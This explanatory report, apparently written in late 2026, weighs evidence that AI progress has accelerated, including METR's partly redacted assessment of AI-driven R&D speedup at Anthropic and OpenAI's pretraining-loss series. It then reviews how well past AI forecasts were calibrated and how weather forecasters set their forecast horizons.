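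The jump between the fifth and sixth models is weaker evidence of a change of pace than a standard test suggests. By that test, steady progress would produce such a large jump there only about once in 250 tries, but this assumes that the analyst chose that gap before seeing the scores. The same test shows almost no evidence of a jump at the gap just before it. With eight models, an analyst could look for a jump at any of seven gaps or a bend at any of six models. Someone who tries all 13 and reports the best one could mistake steady progress for a change of pace as often as once in 20 tries.

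An analyst can correct for this by simulating thousands of straight-line series with the same amount of noise as the real data, running the same search on each, and counting how often it finds a break as strong as the one in the real data. If there is time, a better check is to fix the break date now and test it only on models that come out later.

The simulated errors need to be correlated in the same way as the real ones. If surprises carry over from one model to the next, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a jump followed by growth at the old pace is ordinary, and a test that assumes independent errors will detect breaks far too often.

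### The question from 2025

METR's first paper on task time horizons suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* calls this speculative because it depended on six data points. By January 2026, METR had data on more models, and the newer ones followed the faster trend, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, although the new tasks explain some of the change.

Epoch AI examined four measures of capability in April 2026 and found that three had accelerated, around the time developers started using much more reinforcement learning and building models that reason step by step. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index made from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which may explain the difference, but it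 proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its own public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A 100% acceleration would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.5 months.

The argument started again in February 2026 over Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour task time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concluded from the estimate's very wide interval that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

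### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Anthropic then let METR look at evidence that outsiders don't normally see. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal records on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

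The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

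The first range is for the ratio of two slopes on one index, while the second has to cover whatever might make that ratio a poor guide to progress. METR says 1.9 could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. Most of the project's staff settled on about two, but some disagreed.

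A ratio of slopes is sensitive to the slower slope. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. If the earlier pace had been 18, the ratio would drop to 1.6. The confidence interval also assumes there is a bend and covers only how sharp it is, so it doesn't rule out a jump.

### Models that nobody outside can test

In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models from this year, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

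The last few points in a series have the most influence on its final slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change, but that the internal models make this argument hard to defend.

Adding internal models also requires dating every model by the same event. If an analyst dated old models by release and new ones by the end of training, a two-month gap between the two events would look like 5 points of extra progress at the current pace. Several versions of one model also don't count as separate evidence. Because some points on METR's chart share dates, the forum user dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that they are versions of the same underlying model.

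### How much of it is due to AI?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

METR reached the 80% without an experiment, partly by elimination, since it is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

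Code output is another clue. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used that figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. Even if it is right, progress could have sped up less than output, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

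Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

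The episode also shows how much wording can matter when the numbers are hidden. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

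### Other explanations for Anthropic's bend

Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of Claude models, and a larger model could raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, and it fitted quite well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep, or 1.69 times when allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers. Most of the increase in slope therefore remains even with a jump. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

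Anthropic may also have been catching up. The forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, and the best models overall are not improving at four times the original rate. Both speedups could then come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it later.

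Scores on Anthropic's index give this some support. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports AECI scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, which OpenAI released 11 months apart. That is 24 points a year, not far below Anthropic's present 29, and it came before coding agents were very useful. The comparison depends on two hand-picked models, but it shows that a company can move nearly this fast without much help from AI. It is also hard to reconcile with a share as high as 80%, unless AI took over just as the gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

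Greater spending is another possible explanation. METR's finding about training compute rules out only one kind of spending. Companies can also hire more researchers, buy more training tasks or move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a "non-AI factor". Money spent on running AI agents counts both as research spending and as part of AI's contribution, because it pays for the work the agents do.

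### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, gives a different kind of series. It tracks the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of the company's own code that they had not seen in training. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and the model with which OpenAI began solving major mathematics problems is at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the second model as if it were choosing among 2.1.

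OpenAI published figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the series, without using OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is large mostly because the loss barely fell during the slow period. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in 2023, and the base models of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were all at about 0.90. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is less than three times the average.

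OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar account based on public information. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. gw regards this as the default explanation, which is reasonable given OpenAI's statement.

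Measurement problems could also have distorted the series. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The token change would affect the older end of the chart, not the bend in 2026. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens, tested one of its own base models on OpenAI's sample and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This at least shows that another company can use the measure.

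Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scores 137, below o1's 142.5. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and described loss as an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a basis for limits. That curve also leaves out these gains, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 140.

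### Do the series agree?

| Series | Models covered | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public index | public models from all companies | 1.9 times as fast from April 2024 |
| METR's task time horizons | mostly public models | 1.4 times as fast from October 2024, by Epoch AI's fit |
| AECI | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's base models | 7.1 times as fast from February 2026 |
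| Google DeepMind's internal index | Google's | no significant change as of October 2026 |

The dates of the changes span almost two years. The first two series probably record the same event, the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then and bent downwards only when pretraining improved again. This makes sense if the earlier gains came from reinforcement learning.

Google's result is evidence against a general acceleration in 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October that the company's index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in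 recent gains, according to The News International.

The series are only partly independent. AECI copies Epoch AI's method, and both indexes combine benchmarks that developers watch closely. They can still disagree about recent models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agentic coding, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Pretraining loss avoids the problems of benchmarks, but OpenAI's loss can't be used to check Anthropic's pace of progress. The 1.9-fold figure therefore still depends on one company's index, which is mostly calculated from data that outsiders can't reproduce.

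### What would separate the explanations

The explanations for Anthropic's bend lead to different expectations for the next year.

| Explanation | Rise in AECI over the next year | What should happen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | about 15 points | other companies jump when they release much larger models |
| A jump and a moderately steeper slope | about 25 | little to distinguish it |
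| Late gains from reinforcement learning | up to 29, with no further bend | companies that started late each show one bend |
| Greater spending | falls when budgets and hiring grow more slowly | pace follows spending, whether or not staff use AI heavily |
| AI speeding up research | more than 29, and still rising | companies that rely on AI as heavily also speed up |

A year of new scores would partly settle whether the pace has changed. If Anthropic finishes eight more models, evenly spaced over that year, and their scores scatter around the trend by 2 points, the standard error of the new slope will be about 2.2 points a year. That is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 15 points a year from one of 29, but not to distinguish 25 from 29 with any confidence.

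OpenAI's loss allows a quicker test. The company expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, its models would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old pace. Reaching it quickly would not prove that AI was responsible, since a backlog of research could sustain the faster pace for that long. A slowdown would be ambiguous too, because the unpredictable part of any text sets a floor on the loss, and nobody knows how close the models are to it.

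Trend lines alone can't separate AI's contribution from that of spending, because the two have grown together. To separate them, a company would have to vary one without the other, for example by giving randomly chosen research teams older AI models for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. METR's experience with open-source developers suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.

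## How often have outcomes fallen inside the forecast ranges?

Most forecasts of AI milestones are for dates that haven't arrived yet. The ranges that can be checked so far are for quantities such as benchmark scores and company revenue, usually a year or two ahead. In a survey about 2025, 81% of respondents' 80% ranges for benchmark scores contained the outcome. Their ranges for revenue contained it much less often, as did the ranges that forecasters gave in 2021 for two well-known benchmarks.

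### Scoring a range

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, is unreliable when measured on only a few questions. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run still has a one-in-six chance of seeing at least eight out of ten outcomes fall inside them. Forecasters can also raise their coverage simply by giving wider ranges.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute now also uses a version called the Brier Index, on which higher scores are better. Constant 50% guesses score 50% on the index and perfect foresight scores 100%,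 according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

For ranges, the interval score adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the outcome misses}$$

Here *α* is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range. A 60% range has an *α* of 0.4, so each hour between the outcome and the nearest end of the range adds a penalty of five points. The table shows the score for a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours, first in hours and then in doublings.

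| Outcome | Score in hours | Score in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 25 | 1.4 |
| 60 hours | 25 + 5 × 20 = 125 | 1.4 + 5 × 0.58 = 4.3 |
| 10 hours | 25 + 5 × 5 = 50 | 1.4 + 5 × 0.58 = 4.3 |

The factor 2/*α* gives forecasters a reason to report their ranges honestly. Raising the top of this range by an hour adds one point for width but removes five points if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is above 20%, so the forecaster does best by putting the ends at her real 20% and 80% quantiles.

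The last column suits a growing quantity better. Outcomes of 60 and 10 hours both miss a range of 15 to 40 hours by a factor of 1.5, but when scored in hours, the high outcome gets four times the penalty. A range of 150 to 400 hours is equally precise relative to its size, but it is ten times wider in hours. An average of scores in hours over several years would therefore mostly reflect the last year.

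### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. These were the first results, for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
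|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may partly explain the misses. But a team of experienced forecasters working without that limit had put a MATH score of 50% at about their 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

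The size of the MATH error was also partly due to luck. The record was about 7% until a paper reporting 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline. If the paper had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer forecasts were wrong even without such close timing. Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, but the best model had already scored 69.6% two years earlier.

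In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts with the outcomes after the second deadline. The June 2023 MATH outcome of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had made a year earlier, and the MMLU outcome of 86.4% was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's range for MATH contained the outcome, but its median for MMLU was about 72.5%, and the outcome was far outside its distribution. Two outcomes can reveal a bad forecast, but they are too few to show that any forecaster is well calibrated.

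### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the answers to the 38 questions that have been resolved so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

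| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

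Steinhardt reports that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They had not taken account of the paper reporting a score of 50.3%, which came out at about the time they were answering. That result led them to raise their forecasts considerably in the final stage.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple formulas. The result is therefore weaker evidence about AI forecasts, since little in AI was slow-moving.

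The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to make forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Each numerical question received usable 80% ranges from between 111 and 149 people. Epoch AI analysed the results.

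| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
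| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The share was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for the other two questions. Giving a range was optional, so the people who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

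The respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The respondents had doubted that AI could give novices much help with biological weapons.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

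The AI Digest's survey for 2026, run with the AI Futures Project, covers benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on researchers' productivity and public opinion. It has no final results yet because the questions close on 31 December. Some other forecasts with the same deadline already look too low.

Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, forecast the longest 80% task time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was then 1.5 hours, so the experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, METR's old long-run pace. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above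 the public's median and within 20 minutes of the experts'.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. Her median forecast for the longest 50% task time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

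Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) calls the forecast much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

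The January range may turn out to be more accurate than she feared. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports METR's November finding that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is roughly 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess. Measurement error could put the outcome inside or outside the range. If METR's estimate were 45 hours, a correction like the one it made in March, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%, could bring it back inside. The November tasks also differ from those she had in mind.

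Extending a trend would have worked well here. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon would have to double every 5.7 months to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, or every 4.3 months to reach 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile. METR's revised suite, published two weeks after her forecast, gave the same 4.3-month doubling time for the trend since 2023. Cotra had started from the slower long-run trend and moved only part of the way towards the recent one.

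Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then, AI had clearly played a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. AI had not clearly managed any of the harder tasks, though it had proved new theorems good enough, in her view, to meet the spirit of the task of publishing in a top mathematics or computer science venue.

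She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The count alone does not show this, because it is consistent with her original probabilities.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* gives a single path with no ranges, so AI Futures Project grades it by how fast events are following that path. A score of 1 means events are keeping pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace in February at about 0.65.

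That number depends on how the authors combine their predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so weighting all 15 equally gives 0.75. The authors preferred to average the categories because they consider computing power less informative about how capable AI has become.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
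| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade for task time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which forecast is used. The higher grade compares actual progress with a typical fast run of the authors' model. The lower grade compares it with the curve they published, which contained an error. Progress was about a third slower than that curve showed.

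The forecast for AI's effect on the speed of research received the lowest grade, 0.17. One of the authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The grade therefore reflects both a forecasting error and a correction to the starting point.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9, after dropping some older predictions and separating public from internal AI systems. Their biggest numerical error was predicting a rise in public concern that a poll did not show. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. By November, the effect on research, which had been the worst category in February, was about five months ahead of the scenario.

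The authors also use the grade to forecast the remaining events, adjusting their dates to the measured pace. At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, their Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method assumes that later events will be delayed by the same proportion as earlier ones, and the change in the research category is a reason to doubt that.

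### Where forecasts were too slow or too fast

Errors in benchmark forecasts have changed direction over time. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated progress in language and mathematics, while those in the 2025 survey were close on most tests and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, forecasters again underestimated growth in task time horizons. Raising every forecast in response to the first two contests would have made the SWE-bench forecasts worse.

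Revenue was the largest miss in the 2025 survey. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, when revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra made much the same mistake, predicting $17 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* overestimated revenue. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), revenue in spring 2026 was well below the $100 billion a year that the essay had sketched, although AI had met the essay's benchmark predictions.

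Forecasts of wider effects have been too high for public concern and too low for biological risk. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a larger effect, though its lowest plausible figure for the company's overall acceleration is 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range.

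Very few of the dates forecast for major milestones have arrived. The clearest case is the Olympiad gold medal, which came much earlier than either group in the tournament expected. For the other milestones, we can only see how the forecasts have been revised. The *AI 2027* forecasts swung by several years within months, which suggests that the range around any one median should be wide.

No group of forecasters has been consistently the most accurate. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, but in the 2026 LEAP survey the superforecasters predicted faster progress. Their median date for an 80% task time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. The Mythos result was only 1.4 doublings short of that threshold, or about six months at METR's doubling rate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the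 same as those who expected it later.

### Why the record is thin

Many forecasts can't be used to check calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but it gave no probabilities for them. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

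The 906 ranges in the 2025 survey cover only seven outcomes, and when an outcome was surprising, most respondents' ranges missed it. The outcomes are also strongly correlated, because a single advance, such as training models to reason step by step, can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking in the same year. The seven questions may therefore amount to only two or three independent tests.

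Outcomes can be hard to establish even when the question seemed clear. In the 2025 survey, the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating before the year ended. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, and Epoch AI later corrected the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%.

A question in the 2026 survey could cause a similar dispute. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* divide 70% of their probability almost equally among four answers, all under 4.5 months. Faisal reports METR's latest figure as 3.6 months, which is in a band the traders gave 17%. But METR's new tasks will count in the market only if they are a clear successor to the old ones, with comparable difficulty at each task length. That is debatable because METR has added work that needs judgement.

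Forecasts of rare events take the longest to test. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. After ten years, a forecaster who says 0% has an 82% chance of having a better score than one who says 2%, even though 2% is correct.

### From one year to ten

Good coverage at one year is weak evidence that ranges at five or ten years are reliable, because errors in a growth rate compound. A forecaster who tripled the correct revenue for 2024 would have got a figure for 2025 that was too low by a factor of 1.6. Repeating that error for three years would make the forecast too low by a factor of about four. Underestimates of benchmark scores are more limited because scores cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 60% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.7.

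Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance by five years out. A later study of political quantities that change slowly found a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years, equivalent to assigning a 74% probability to every outcome that occurred. AI capability has not changed slowly, so the five-year finding is probably the better guide.

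In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the short-term results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next large group of the tournament's questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

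## How do other forecasting fields set horizons and state uncertainty?

Some forecasters have far more past cases to learn from than AI forecasters do. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page lists individual errors for US forecasts of Atlantic storms back to 1970. Intelligence analysts have no comparable public record and rely more on agreed wording to express uncertainty. Epidemiologists, central banks and climate scientists fall between the two.

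### Weather

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and small errors in that estimate grow as the forecast extends further ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts. One uses the best available data, and the other 50 use slightly altered starting conditions and models, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. If 36 of the 51 have rain in Paris on Thursday, the raw probability of rain is about 70%. The range of the forecasts can be narrow one week and wide the next, depending on the weather.

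ECMWF checks whether the ensemble's standard deviation matches the typical error of its mean, as it should on average. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report a very good match last winter for the large-scale pattern of high and low pressure, but the ranges for temperature about 1.5 km up were too narrow. They also sorted forecasts by width to see whether wider ones had larger errors. Width was only a moderate guide to error one day ahead, but it was a good one by the sixth day.

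*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) measured how far ahead weather forecasts are useful by comparing ECMWF's ensemble forecasts with climatology, the range of past weather for the same place and time of year. It set the horizon at the point where the ensemble was no longer significantly more accurate than climatology. For conditions at one place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days, depending on the quantity being forecast. Averages over larger areas or longer periods remained predictable for longer, and forecasters can predict El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. AI forecasters have mostly set their horizons by judging when chips, money or the pace of research might change, rather than by testing when their forecasts stop being more accurate than a simple alternative.

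Single forecasts have a shorter horizon than ensembles. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) put the horizon for single forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. When they ran ensembles with starting errors a tenth of today's size and assumed a perfect model, the horizon grew by up to five days. They concluded that day-to-day weather probably can't be predicted much beyond two weeks, however good the models and data become.

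AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions for Google DeepMind's GraphCast until its forecasts matched the later weather as closely as possible. The forecasts then kept some skill for at least 33 days. Nobody can yet do this for a real forecast, because the adjustment requires knowing the later weather. The adjusted conditions cut GraphCast's error by 86% at ten days but cut a second AI model's error by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment must compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

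Another reason for caution is that AI weather models are a poor tool for testing whether tiny errors limit forecasts, because such errors hardly grow in them. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the "butterfly effect", the very rapid growth of tiny errors that sets the two-week limit in theory. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. When they ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, tiny errors grew much faster and the useful forecast horizon fell from 9.3 days to 2.

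Rain forecasts use a probability with an exact definition. In the United States, "40%" means a 40% chance of at least 0.01 inches of rain, or the equivalent in snow, at any given point in the forecast area, normally within a 12-hour period. The National Weather Service calls 20% a "slight chance", 30–50% a "chance" and 60–70% "likely". According to the American Meteorological Society's *probability of precipitation (POP)* entry, the nationwide programme began in 1966.

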